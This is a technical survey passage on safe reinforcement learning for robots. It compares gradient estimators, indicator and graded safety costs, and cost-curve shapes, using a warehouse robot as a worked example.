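PPO and its Lagrangian version use the score-function gradient. They treat the dynamics as a black box, as *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) points out, and so need a lot of simulated experience. The standard pathwise method is Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), which differentiates through short stretches of simulation and uses a learned critic to estimate the return after each stretch. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) trains a drone under a safety constraint by differentiating through the drone's flight dynamics.

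Methods such as soft actor-critic differentiate a learned critic with respect to the action. The cost is used only as numbers in the critic's training data, so it can be a non-differentiable indicator. The accuracy of the gradient then depends on how well the critic fits.

| Method | What it differentiates | Can it use an indicator cost? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, with or without a Lagrangian | The policy's action probabilities | Yes |
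| Soft actor-critic | The policy and a learned critic | Yes |
| SHAC | The policy, cost, dynamics and critic | No |
| Dual-variable update | Nothing; it uses the average cost | Yes |
| Planner that samples action sequences and keeps the cheapest | Nothing | Yes |
| Planner that improves one sequence by gradient descent | The cost and dynamics | No |
| Control barrier filter | The barrier function | No |

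A safety filter can get its derivatives from a simulator. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to simulate a candidate action followed by a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, and differentiate each safety condition along the trajectory with respect to that action. Each condition then becomes a linear limit on the action. These limits are approximate, so the paper suggests adding margins or staying close to the backup action. It leaves experiments with such a simulator to future work. A filter that only accepts or rejects a proposed action needs no derivatives, because it can simulate the manoeuvre and check whether any safety condition is violated.

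### Rare violations

The two estimates behave differently in the following one-step problem. Suppose a robot's position is normally distributed with mean $\theta=0$ and standard deviation $\sigma=0.5$ m, and the cost is 1 if the position is above a limit of 1 m and 0 otherwise. The limit is two standard deviations from the mean, so the expected cost is $\Phi(-2)=0.023$. Its true gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $\varphi(2)/0.5=0.108$, so moving the mean 1 cm towards the limit adds about 0.001 to the expected cost.

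The pathwise estimate is exactly 0, however many samples are drawn, because the cost is flat at every sampled position. Every sample gives the same gradient, so the measured variance is also 0 and the wrong estimate looks precise.

The score-function estimate averages $c(x)\,(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$. It is right on average, but only samples beyond the limit contribute, and they make up one in 44. The relative variance of one sample works out at about 44, so reducing the standard error to 10% of the gradient takes about 4,400 samples. The number depends strongly on how far away the limit is:

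| Distance from mean to limit | Chance of violation | Samples for 10% relative standard error | Expected violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 210 | 107 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 580 | 93 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 4,400 | 100 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 75,000 | 100 |

The cost has the same jump in every row, but samples cross it at different rates, and the estimate always takes roughly 100 violations. Replacing the jump with a straight ramp from 0.95 to 1.05 m only reduces the number of samples needed at two standard deviations from 4,400 to 4,100. The difficulty for score-function methods is that violations are rare, and making the cost differentiable does not solve this.

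This difficulty grows as training succeeds, because a safer policy produces fewer violations. If one delivery in 1,000 includes a violation, collecting 100 violations takes about 100,000 deliveries. Training can tolerate more than 10% error in a single update, since errors partly cancel over many updates, but the signal is still weak. A designer can start more simulated deliveries in crowded aisles, correcting for the oversampling when estimating the average cost, or use a cost that becomes positive earlier, such as one based on stopping distance.

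### Steep slopes and hidden errors

Many simulators replace true jumps with very steep slopes, for example by modeling contact as a stiff spring. The pathwise gradient is then correct on average, but an estimate from a small batch can still be wrong.

The ramp above has a slope of 10, and 1.1% of samples land on it, so the average slope is 0.109, which is correct. But a batch of 50 samples has a 58% chance of missing the ramp, in which case both the estimated gradient and its measured variance are zero. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. The pathwise estimate needs about 9,100 samples for a 10% relative standard error, twice as many as the score-function estimate.

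Their experiments in 2022 showed the effects on simple physical tasks. In one, the algorithm chose 200 forces to apply to a block so that it would push a second block to a target. Pathwise gradients did better when the contact spring was soft, with a stiffness of 10, and score-function gradients did better when the stiffness was 1,000. In a task with friction, the pathwise method improved faster at first, then got worse after the object slid off a box, because its gradients did not account for the edge. In a third task, a paddle had to bounce balls to a target. After training, the pathwise method still missed many of the balls, while the score-function method succeeded.

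### Mixing the two estimates

Since each estimate works well in different places, an algorithm can combine them. With $\hat g_1$ as the pathwise estimate and $\hat g_0$ as the score-function estimate, the mixture is

$$\hat g=\alpha\,\hat g_1+(1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_0]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_0]+\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_1]}.$$

This choice of $\alpha$, called inverse-variance weighting, gives the least noisy mixture if the variances are accurate and the estimates independent. It fails on the indicator cost because the pathwise samples are all zero, so their variance is zero, $\alpha=1$, and the mixture is zero.

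Suh and colleagues therefore capped $\alpha$ by requiring $\varepsilon+\alpha B\le\gamma$, where $B$ is the size of the disagreement $\hat g_1-\hat g_0$, $\varepsilon$ is a bound on the error of the score-function estimate, and $\gamma$ is the largest error the designer accepts. In the example, $B$ is about 0.108. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.02$, $\alpha$ can be at most about 0.09, and the mixture is about 0.098 instead of zero. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\gamma$, the rule uses only the score-function estimate. In their tests, the capped mixture succeeded wherever the score-function method did and was slightly faster on the friction and paddle tasks.

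The weakness is that $\varepsilon$ comes from the noisy estimate that the mixture was supposed to improve. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments and found that $\gamma$ had to be retuned for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. With small batches, the rule often ignored pathwise gradients that would have helped.

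Their replacement looks for jumps by comparing how much the costs vary with how much the slopes vary. It uses the inverse-variance mixture only if

$$\hat v+\varepsilon_v\;\ge\;2(1-\beta)\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f]}{\sigma^2}-2\lVert\bar g_1\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the sampled cost, $\hat v$ the measured variance of its slopes, $\varepsilon_v$ an allowance for sampling error and $\bar g_1$ the average slope. The tolerance $\beta$ says how far the function may depart from a quadratic. If the test fails, the algorithm uses only the score-function estimate. On the indicator example with $\beta=0.3$, the right side is about 0.12 and the left side is zero, so the test correctly detects the jump. The same setting worked on all the repeated tasks, as did almost any value between 0.1 and 0.9.

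The test can detect a jump only if some sample crosses it. In the example, a batch of 50 contains no violation 32% of the time. In those batches, every cost and slope is zero, so the test passes and both estimates are zero. Neither mixing rule solves the problem of rare violations.

Onoda and colleagues also tested whether bias is the main obstacle in ordinary robot training. They made contact 10 times stiffer for a simulated four-legged robot and 50 times stiffer for a one-legged hopper. A mixture weighted by inverse variance for each time step and action dimension, with no test for jumps, gave the best returns on both robots. Suh and colleagues' cap did no better than plain inverse-variance weighting, even after tuning. On the hopper, score-function gradients alone beat pathwise gradients alone.

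The conclusion that variance matters more than bias on these tasks is reasonable for stiff but continuous contact. It does not extend to an indicator safety cost in the same simulator, because the pathwise gradient of such a cost is zero however well the algorithm controls variance.

### Recent work on contact gradients

Researchers have also tried to make pathwise gradients usable for costs that depend on contact. Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, measured the error in the pathwise gradient for a ball that bounces off a wall. With 1,024 samples, the error stayed low until the ball hit the wall, then grew with every further step. To avoid stiff contacts, their algorithm shortens the stretch of simulation that it differentiates. It achieved 40% more reward than methods without simulator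 gradients on a set of walking tasks. For a cost on collisions, however, this shortening removes the derivative through the collision itself, and the critic has to supply the missing information.

In *∇Mimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) traced the failures to a few extreme samples. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to copy recorded human movements, using the exact derivatives of a full contact simulator. When the feet nearly touch, one of these derivatives grows in inverse proportion to the gap between them. Without special rules for these near-contacts, the gradients from single samples reached $6.5\times10^{24}$ times the median size, enough to swamp the rest of the batch.

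To check whether the ordinary samples were sound, Lu and Chen computed gradients along the same trajectories from the simulator, which gives exact gradients, and from a smooth learned model. For most samples, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of about 0.9. For the largest 0.1% of exact gradients, the learned model's gradients were typically less than half as large and agreed less well in direction. Lu and Chen therefore kept the exact gradients but clipped each sample's gradient relative to the median at every backward step. Their policy levelled off at a tracking score of 0.929. PPO reached 0.721 after six hours and stayed below 0.82 in three longer runs, while standard SHAC stopped within minutes because its gradients exploded.

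Clipping suits this task because the reward's gradient points towards the reference movement almost everywhere, so losing a few samples hardly matters. Clipping could be harmful for a steep safety cost. On the ramp described earlier, 99% of samples have a slope of zero and the remaining 1% carry the entire gradient. The median slope is therefore zero, and clipping the gradient relative to the median would leave the constraint with no effect on the policy.

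Softer contact makes gradients less erratic, but a policy trained with it may not work on a real robot. In *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026), Aditya, Cheng and colleagues trained a humanoid on four movements at three levels of contact stiffness, then ran each policy five times in a different simulator.

| Stiffness setting in training | Falls in 20 runs | Extra foot penetration in training |
|---|---|---|
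| 50 | 20 | 10.6–13.5 mm |
| 100 | 16 | 8.1–10.8 mm |
| 300 | 0 | 2.9–3.4 mm |

At the stiffest setting, training averaged over nearby states. Whenever a contact force exceeded 400 N, the simulator made ten copies of the robot with slightly different foot positions and velocities, ran them for two control steps and continued from their average state. Plain SHAC stalled at a low reward. With averaging, it needed less than a tenth of PPO's samples and tracked three of the four movements more accurately. On the fourth, a jump, PPO had a slightly lower error, but the robot kept both feet on the ground. The policies also ran on a real robot, but the evidence is video, without measured errors.

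Aditya and colleagues state that their method needs continuous contact forces, because averaging derivatives cannot in general recover the effect of a jump. An indicator cost has the same problem, since the average of ten zero slopes is still zero.

Another approach keeps the simulated motion unchanged and alters only its derivatives. *Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model* (2026) describes a simulator, DiffMJX, that provides contact gradients before two objects touch. This resembles replacing a contact cost with a clearance cost, because a near miss now has a nonzero gradient. *DiffContact* (2026) mentions a walking method that simulates the full robot but takes gradients from a simplified single-body model. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, warn that the direction such a method returns need not be the gradient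 of the original objective, or of any objective. A designer who uses such a method should check that the true cost falls during training.

### Smoothing the problem instead of the cost

*Randomised smoothing* replaces a function with its average over random disturbances of the input:

$$f_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[f(\theta+\sigma w)\big].$$

The cost function stays the same, so a position of 0.99 m still has cost 0 and one of 1.01 m still has cost 1, but training now minimises the average cost around $\theta$. In the worked example, that average is the smooth curve $\Phi((\theta-1)/0.5)$. A policy that chooses actions at random already smooths its objective in this way, which is why PPO can learn from an indicator cost.

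An algorithm can estimate the slope of the smoothed function from cost values alone. *Stochastic Linesearch Methods for Stochastic Variational Inequality Problems* (2026) gives a formula for disturbances spread evenly over a ball of radius $\eta$. In one dimension it reduces to

$$\frac{f(\theta+\eta)-f(\theta-\eta)}{2\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.5$ m and $\theta=0.8$ m, one test point (1.3 m) is beyond the 1 m limit and the other (0.3 m) is not, so the slope is 1. At $\theta=0.3$ m, neither is beyond it and the slope is zero. Smoothing therefore gives the algorithm useful information only when $\theta$ is within $\eta$ of the limit.

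Wider noise gives a nonzero gradient farther from the limit but changes the problem more. For a function whose slope never exceeds $L$, smoothing over a ball of radius $\delta$ changes its value by at most $L\delta$, according to *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026). Clearance changes by at most a metre for each metre the robot moves, so smoothing over a 5 cm radius changes it by at most 5 cm. An indicator has no such bound, because its smoothed value exactly at the limit is one half however small the noise.

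The designer could instead replace the jump with a hand-made S-shaped curve. *Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (2026) objects that the error from doing this inside a simulation is hard to predict or control, whereas estimates based on random disturbances are unbiased for a clearly defined smoothed objective. The two kinds of smoothing can be identical when the noise acts directly on the constraint quantity. For example, averaging an indicator over logistic noise gives exactly the logistic S-curve. They differ when the noise enters through the robot's actions, because the physics then determines how far it spreads. Steering noise moves a fast robot further sideways than a slow one, so it blurs the limit more at high speed.

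Shu and colleagues also distinguish between smoothing the objective, the motion from one step to the next, and the collision check. These generally lead to different problems. Smoothing the objective averages over many simulated collisions without changing any of them, whereas smoothing the contact forces changes the collisions. In the model that Aditya and colleagues used, for example, small forces act before surfaces touch, so a cost based on force would register some contacts that had not happened.

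Noise can also make a policy more cautious. In one of Suh and colleagues' examples, the goal is to hit a pivoting bar with a ball and transfer as much momentum as possible, but the ball misses if it is aimed slightly too far. Optimizing with pathwise gradients moved the aim so far that the ball missed, while optimizing with score-function gradients kept the aim a safe distance short of missing because some of the noisy samples had missed.

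The noise therefore sets the safety margin. To keep the expected cost at 0.023, the robot's mean position must stay two standard deviations from the limit, which is 1 m when $\sigma$ is 0.5 m but 20 cm when $\sigma$ is 0.1 m. Many algorithms reduce the noise as training proceeds, so the policy can move closer to people while its average cost stays the same. If the warehouse operator needs a fixed clearance, the designer should build it into the limit and run acceptance tests with the noise the robot will have in service.

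## Counting violations or grading how close they are

PPO and similar methods can learn from either an indicator cost or a graded one, because the score-function gradient needs only cost values. The choice between them depends on what the cost limit should mean to the people who approve the robot, and on how much the policy has to learn from near misses.

An indicator cost for the warehouse robot could be 1 for every time step with less than half a metre of clearance, and 0 otherwise. Its total is a count that a safety officer can check against video, and there is little to dispute because the half metre is the only number anyone has chosen. A graded cost also requires choosing a shape and a scale, and rescaling it changes the total even when the robot drives the same way. But the indicator doesn't distinguish a clearance of 49 cm from a collision, or a clearance of 51 cm from an empty floor.

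### Limits that people can read

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed indicators as a general way to specify behaviour. They worked on video-game characters, which may have to keep off lava or look at a marker. If $p_t$ is the probability of the unwanted behaviour at step $t$, the expected discounted cost is $\sum_t\gamma^t p_t$. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives

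$$\frac{J_c(\pi)}{\sum_t\gamma^t}=\frac{\sum_t\gamma^t p_t}{\sum_t\gamma^t},$$

a weighted average of probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. The designer can therefore write "on lava in at most 1% of steps" before any training. With other costs, a sensible limit may be hard to guess. Roy and colleagues cite researchers who first had to train an unconstrained policy to see what totals were typical.

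An indicator $c$ is also easy to reverse. To require a behaviour in at least 90% of steps, the designer uses $1-c$ as the cost and limits the behaviour's absence to 10% of steps. If the designer instead added a reward bonus for the behaviour, the agent could learn to delay finishing the task to collect more bonuses.

To test the usual alternative, they trained agents on reward minus a weighted indicator for each unwanted behaviour. They tried seven weights per behaviour, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the reward. When the only rule was to face the marker 90% of the time, every weight produced a policy that complied. When they added a rule to stay off lava 99% of the time, only 2 of 49 combinations produced a policy that obeyed both rules and navigated well. When they added a third rule, about energy, none of the 343 combinations did.

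Agents trained with constraints obeyed each of five rules when it was imposed alone. When all five were imposed together, the agents still obeyed them but never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding another indicator constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Training went faster still when that constraint's dual variable could also raise the weight on the ordinary reward.

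These experiments are good evidence for using constraints rather than penalty weights, but they do not compare indicators with graded costs, because the penalties used indicators too. The case for indicators rests on the argument about meaning. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats that argument and warns that arbitrary cost functions can lead to unforeseen behaviour.

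### From a count to a probability

A limit on the average number of violating steps also limits the chance of any violation. Let $U_t$ be 1 if step $t$ violates the limit and 0 otherwise, and let $N=\sum_t U_t$ be the count for one episode. If the episode contains a violation, $N$ is at least 1, and if it contains none, $N$ is 0. A variable that is 1 for episodes with a violation and 0 for the rest is therefore never larger than $N$. Taking averages gives

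$$P(N\ge 1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[N].$$

This is the union bound, and it holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. Holding the average count to 0.01, or one violating step per 100 deliveries, is enough to keep the chance of a violation under 1% per delivery. An acceptance test can check that chance directly, because 300 deliveries without a violation give 95% confidence that it is below 1%.

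The bound can be much stricter than the designer intended. The exact relation is

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=P(N\ge 1)\times\mathbb{E}[N\mid N\ge 1].$$

If the robot typically stays too close for two seconds, each unsafe delivery adds 20 steps to the count. An average count of 0.01 per delivery then means that one delivery in 2,000 contains a violation.

The bound is useless when the cost limit is large. Safety Gym's limit of 25 guarantees only that the probability is at most 25, which is true of any probability. A policy can meet that limit by violating the constraint for 25 steps in every episode, which makes every episode unsafe, or for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 40, which makes 2.5% of episodes unsafe. An operator who sees only the average cannot tell whether the robot brushes past somebody on every delivery or occasionally pins a worker against a shelf.

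This difference can reverse a ranking of algorithms. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) compared their training method of the same name with others, including CUP and P3O, and reported both figures for a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit.

| Method | Average cost per episode | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.87 | 98% |
| CUP | 0.14 | 90% |
| P3O | 0.22 | 88% |

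SB-TRPO has the highest average cost of the three but the fewest unsafe episodes. Dividing average cost by the share of unsafe episodes gives roughly 40 per unsafe episode for SB-TRPO and under 2 for the others.

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive cost limit makes no sense when any violation would be catastrophic. They also showed how policies use up the cost that a limit allows. They trained the swimmer with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which solves a small constrained problem at each update. With a cost limit of zero, 99% of episodes had no violation, compared with only 0.1% at a limit of 15, where the robot still earned little reward.

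However, a limit of zero does not produce zero violations on harder tasks. When a wheeled or sliding robot had to reach goals among hazards, no method kept more than 89% of episodes free of violations, and the safest one earned negative reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy gradients and partly to sparse costs, since the robot incurs a cost for touching a hazard but not for a near miss.

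### Costs that start before the limit

Suppose two policies each complete 100 deliveries without a violation, one passing people at 55 cm and the other at 1.5 m. The indicator cost is zero for both. A cost that becomes positive within 1 m is higher for the first policy, so training can discourage close passes before one becomes a violation. A cost that grades only how far the robot goes past the limit distinguishes a graze from a serious injury, but it stays at zero until the robot has already come too close.

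The probability bound still holds for any graded cost that is never negative and is at least 1 at every violating step, because the total is then at least 1 in every unsafe episode. For example, a cost could rise linearly from 0 at a clearance of 1 m to 1 at 0.5 m and 2 at contact. If its average total per delivery is at most 0.01, the chance of a violation is at most 1%.

But near misses use up the same allowance as violations. Two time steps at 75 cm have a total cost of 1, which is 100 times the limit, so the robot would effectively have to stay a metre away from everyone. Raising the limit to 50 would allow 100 steps at 75 cm, but also 25 steps of contact. A graded cost therefore needs a way to flag near misses without making them interchangeable with violations.

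### AutoCost

He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, studied the effect of changing the cost function while keeping the training algorithm the same. They first found that, in Safety Gym, both CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO brought the average cost down to about 0.5 when the cost limit was 0.5, but neither eliminated violations when the limit was zero.

They then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet if costs are never negative. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but it lost much of its reward because it now optimized only the constraint. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. The limit affects the policy only through the Lagrangian's dual variable. Wagner and colleagues point out that this variable can never fall once the limit is zero, so the result depends heavily on its starting value.

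He and colleagues next replaced the cost with three hand-made ones based on $d_t$, the distance to the nearest hazard at step $t$.

| Cost at step $t$ | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(d_{t-1}-d_t,\,0)$ | Zero violations, poor reward | Almost zero violations, good reward |
| $d_{t-1}-d_t$ | Violations remained | Violations remained |
| 1 if $d_{t-1}-d_t\ge 0$, otherwise 0 | Zero violations, very poor reward | Almost zero violations, very poor reward |

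The cost in the top row is positive whenever the robot moves closer to a hazard, at any distance. The two algorithms behaved differently with this cost, so a designer may need to retest a cost that works well with one before using it with the other.

The cost in the middle row fails because it can be negative. Without discounting, its sum over an episode is $d_0-d_T$, the starting distance minus the final one, so a robot could drive through a hazard and out the other side at no total cost. In the bottom row, the cost is 1 whether the robot moves slightly or far toward a hazard, and, as the formula is written, it is also 1 when the robot stands still. The robot can avoid this cost only by constantly moving away from hazards, which leaves little opportunity to reach a goal.

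Since none of these costs achieved both zero violations and good reward, He and colleagues searched for one automatically. Each candidate was a small neural network with eight distance readings as inputs, four hidden units, one non-negative output and 41 adjustable parameters. The search started with 50 random networks. For each network, the researchers added its output to the original cost and trained one policy with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian. They kept the 10% of networks whose policies had the fewest violations, changed their parameters at random to produce the next 50, and repeated the process. When more than 10% reached zero violations, they kept those with the highest reward. The search took 54 hours on one computer.

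With the winning network, both algorithms reached zero violations on the task used for the search. They also reached zero with a different task, with pillars instead of hazard zones, and with a car-like robot. On a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, because CPO never learned the task. Reward fell for both algorithms.

A map of the winning cost showed that it was positive in a band around each hazard, much like a safety margin, so He and colleagues compared it with margins set by hand. A threefold margin also eliminated violations, but the policies trained with it earned much less reward. This comparison favours the learned cost somewhat, because the search had picked the highest-reward network from many that reached zero violations, while the researchers tried only a few sizes of hand-set margin. A margin between those sizes, or one that tapered off, might have done as well.

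Neither algorithm brought the combined cost down to its limit of zero, even after actual violations had stopped, so the constraint kept pushing the policy away from hazards. This was effective, but the limit no longer described what the policy was allowed to do. The learned cost also failed to eliminate violations when He and colleagues used it without the original one. A designer who trains with such a cost should judge the finished policy by counting violations, as Achiam did with his smoother training cost.

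The experiments are also not a clean comparison of graded costs with indicators. The main text describes the original costs as indicators, but the appendix defines the cost of a hazard zone with radius $R$ as

$$c_t=\max(0,\;R-d_t),$$

where $d_t$ is here the distance to the hazard. This is the depth of penetration, which is already a graded cost. Only the pillar tasks used a cost of 1 for contact. The search ran on hazard zones, so it shows the value of a cost that starts *before* the boundary over one that starts at it. Penetration depth may even have made a zero limit harder to enforce, because cutting the corner of a hazard costs almost nothing.

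### Rules about actions near danger

Engineers who know the machine may be able to write a warning cost without a search. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) used rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". They based the distance in each rule on the robot's maximum speed.

When the robot enters a situation that a rule covers, the software generates many similar situations, for instance with the same close obstacle but different goals. It runs the policy on all of them, and the penalty is the share in which the policy picks the forbidden action. If driving forward is forbidden, a policy that would do so in 30 of 100 situations receives a penalty of 0.3. The robot doesn't have to experience those situations itself. If it collides in a situation that no rule covers, the software creates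 a new rule against repeating the same action nearby.

Calculating the share exactly took 2 minutes 37 seconds, which is far too slow for training. Estimating it from 100 samples took 0.05 seconds and gave an average of 76.0%, compared with the exact figure of 76.5%.

Marchesini and colleagues trained small wheeled robots in simulation and tested them in an unfamiliar arena. The table gives averages over the best policy from each of ten training runs.

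| Training | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a safety term | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| PPO with a penalty for collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| PPO with the rule-based penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with a collision cost | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The rule-based penalty did better than the collision penalty on both measures. Part of its advantage must come from the knowledge in the rules rather than from grading itself, though a simpler version with a fixed-size region around each situation also beat the collision penalty. The rules need to be correct, and they are hard to write for machines whose dynamics are unknown or whose input is a camera image. Because the method uses a penalty, it has no cost limit that an operator could read.

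*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) grades both violations of a written rule and compliance with it. Its measure multiplies the situation's distance from the rule's boundary by the action's distance from the rule's boundary, and the product is negative for violations and positive for compliance. If a rule forbade the warehouse robot from exceeding 0.5 m/s within a metre of a person, such a measure could distinguish slightly exceeding the limit at 95 cm from moving at full speed at 20 cm.

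### A graded cost with a stated probability

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to limit the probability of any violation in an episode, using a cost that a policy could learn from. The direct approach is to use one indicator for whether the episode contains a violation, and require at least a share $1-\delta$ of episodes to be free of violations. They report that this tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was so sparse. An episode with one bad step counts the same as an episode with 500, so a policy that violates the limit in every episode doesn't lower its cost by having fewer bad steps in each one.

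They therefore used a cost for each step. With $n$ steps in an episode and a function $\tilde h(s)$ that is never negative in safe states and grows with distance from danger, the cost is

$$c(s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\delta}{n}\big(e^{-\tilde h(s)}-1\big) & \text{if } s \text{ is safe},\\[2mm] 1-\dfrac{\delta}{n} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and its expected total must be at most zero. Adding $\delta/n$ to the cost of every step makes the formula easier to read. A violating step then costs 1, a safe step costs $\tfrac{\delta}{n}e^{-\tilde h(s)}$, and the limit on the total becomes $\delta$. Costs are now never negative and are at least 1 at every violation, so without discounting the union bound guarantees that the chance of a violation is at most $\delta$.

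The factor $\delta/n$ keeps near misses from overwhelming the limit. Suppose the warehouse operator accepts a 1% chance of a violation in a delivery of 1,000 steps, so $\delta/n=0.00001$. Let $\tilde h$ be the clearance beyond half a metre, divided by half a metre. If the robot passes people at 75 cm for 100 steps, the total cost is $100\times0.00001\times e^{-0.5}\approx0.0006$, or 6% of the allowance. With the straight-line cost above, the total for the same passes would be 50. A robot that spent the whole delivery exactly half a metre from someone would use up the entire allowance, leaving no room for violations.

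This cost still jumps at the boundary. In the humanoid robot tests, $\delta$ was 0.1 and an episode had 500 steps. In the original form, the cost rises from −0.0002 deep inside the safe set to at most 0 at its edge, then jumps to 0.9998. The graded part covers about one five-thousandth of the range. A pathwise gradient would reflect only that part and leave out the jump that marks a violation.

Discounting weakens the guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation in the last of 500 steps counts for only 0.7% as much as one at the start. Mestres and colleagues show that the bound on the probability becomes $\delta\kappa$, where

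$$\kappa=\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{n(1-\gamma)\gamma^{n-1}}.$$

Mestres and colleagues trained with $\gamma=0.99$, for which $\kappa$ is about 30. The bound is then $0.1\times30=3, which is too large to rule anything out. Dividing $\delta/n$ by $\kappa$ would restore the guarantee but make the constraint much stricter. Their software also estimated the constraint from stretches of 24 or 32 steps instead of whole episodes. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet several assumptions of the theory and that the robots were safer in practice than the bounds imply.

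Their training method computes an ordinary PPO update and keeps it if the estimated effect on the constraint is acceptable. Otherwise, it uses the closest acceptable update. They used it to train a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation for three tasks. When walking, the robot had to keep its body high enough and nearly upright, with its weight over its feet. When squatting, its base had to stay at least 40 cm above the ground, and when crawling, its base and head had to stay below 20 cm. In all three tasks, fewer episodes contained a violation than with plain PPO. For walking, the final reward was about the same.

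The most informative comparison is on the squatting task, where each method had five training runs. The new method was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian and earned nearly the same reward. Plain PPO with a safety penalty did about as well as the new method, but only with a suitable penalty weight, which varied greatly between tasks.

A small Crazyflie drone had to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which flew towards it. It had to keep at least 10 cm from obstacles and from the edge of the arena. Here $\tilde h$ depended on the smallest clearance expected over the next half second if nothing changed speed, so the cost rose as an obstacle approached, even before it was near. The violation rate stayed low throughout training. PPO with safety penalties earned a comparable reward but had more violations, and raising the penalties made it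 unstable.

The trained policies also ran on the real humanoid and drone without further training. The drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but the hardware evidence is video, with no count of violations over many trials.

These results support the method as a whole but do not isolate the benefit of grading. Mestres and colleagues say that the graded cost with discounting worked better than the undiscounted per-step indicator, but they give no figures and changed the grading and discounting together. The graded term is so small that it probably matters most in batches with no violations, when a plain indicator would give the policy nothing to learn from. Retraining without the graded term but with the same discount factor would show how much it contributes.

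## The shape and scale of a graded cost

A graded cost needs a curve and a scale. The curve sets how much worse a 20 cm violation is than a 10 cm one, and the scale sets how much a centimetre of lost clearance counts relative to a newton of excess force. Both affect what the trained policy does, even when everyone agrees on the limit.

Let $z$ be the size of the violation in units of 10 cm. With the warehouse robot's half-metre limit, $z$ is −1 at a clearance of 60 cm, 0 at 50 cm, 1 at 40 cm and 5 at contact.

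### Six common curves

| Curve | Formula | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0,z)$ | 0 inside the limit, 1 beyond it |
| Squared hinge | $\max(0,z)^2$ | $2\max(0,z)$ |
| Softplus | $\ln(1+e^{z})$ | $1/(1+e^{-z})$ |
| Logarithmic barrier | $-\ln(-z)$, only for $z<0$ | $-1/z$ |
| Relaxed barrier | $-\ln(-z)$ up to $z=-0.5$, then $2(z+1)^2-\tfrac12+\ln 2$ | $-1/z$, then $4(z+1)$ |
| Saturating (logistic) | $1/(1+e^{-z})$ | $e^{-z}/(1+e^{-z})^2$ |

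The next table gives each curve's value, followed by its slope per 10 cm.

| Curve | 10 cm inside the limit | At the limit | 10 cm beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0; slope 0 | 0; slope jumps from 0 to 1 | 1; slope 1 |
| Squared hinge | 0; slope 0 | 0; slope 0 | 1; slope 2 |
| Softplus | 0.31; slope 0.27 | 0.69; slope 0.50 | 1.31; slope 0.73 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 0; slope 1 | Infinite | Undefined |
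| Relaxed barrier | 0; slope 1 | 2.19; slope 4 | 8.19; slope 8 |
| Saturating (logistic) | 0.27; slope 0.20 | 0.50; slope 0.25 | 0.73; slope 0.20 |

The hinge and the squared hinge are both zero inside the limit, but the squared hinge penalizes large violations more heavily relative to small ones. If the minimum distance is 50 cm and the cost limit applies to a total, one time step of contact uses as much of the allowance as 5 steps at 40 cm with the hinge, or 25 such steps with the squared hinge. The designer should pick the function whose ratio is closer to that of the real harms.

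Softplus is a hinge with a rounded corner. It rises before the robot reaches the limit, which gives early warning but also penalises permitted behaviour. For example, 100 steps at a permitted distance of 60 cm add up to the same cost as 24 steps at 40 cm.

The logarithmic barrier rises without bound as the robot nears the limit. (Despite the name, it is not a control barrier function.) It is undefined beyond the limit, so it cannot guide a half-trained policy that starts in violation. It is also negative far from the limit, −2.3 at a clearance of 1.5 m, so in a plain sum, time in empty aisles would offset the penalty for close passes. *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots* (2019) points out that its curvature also grows without bound, which causes problems for planners that approximate the cost by a quadratic.

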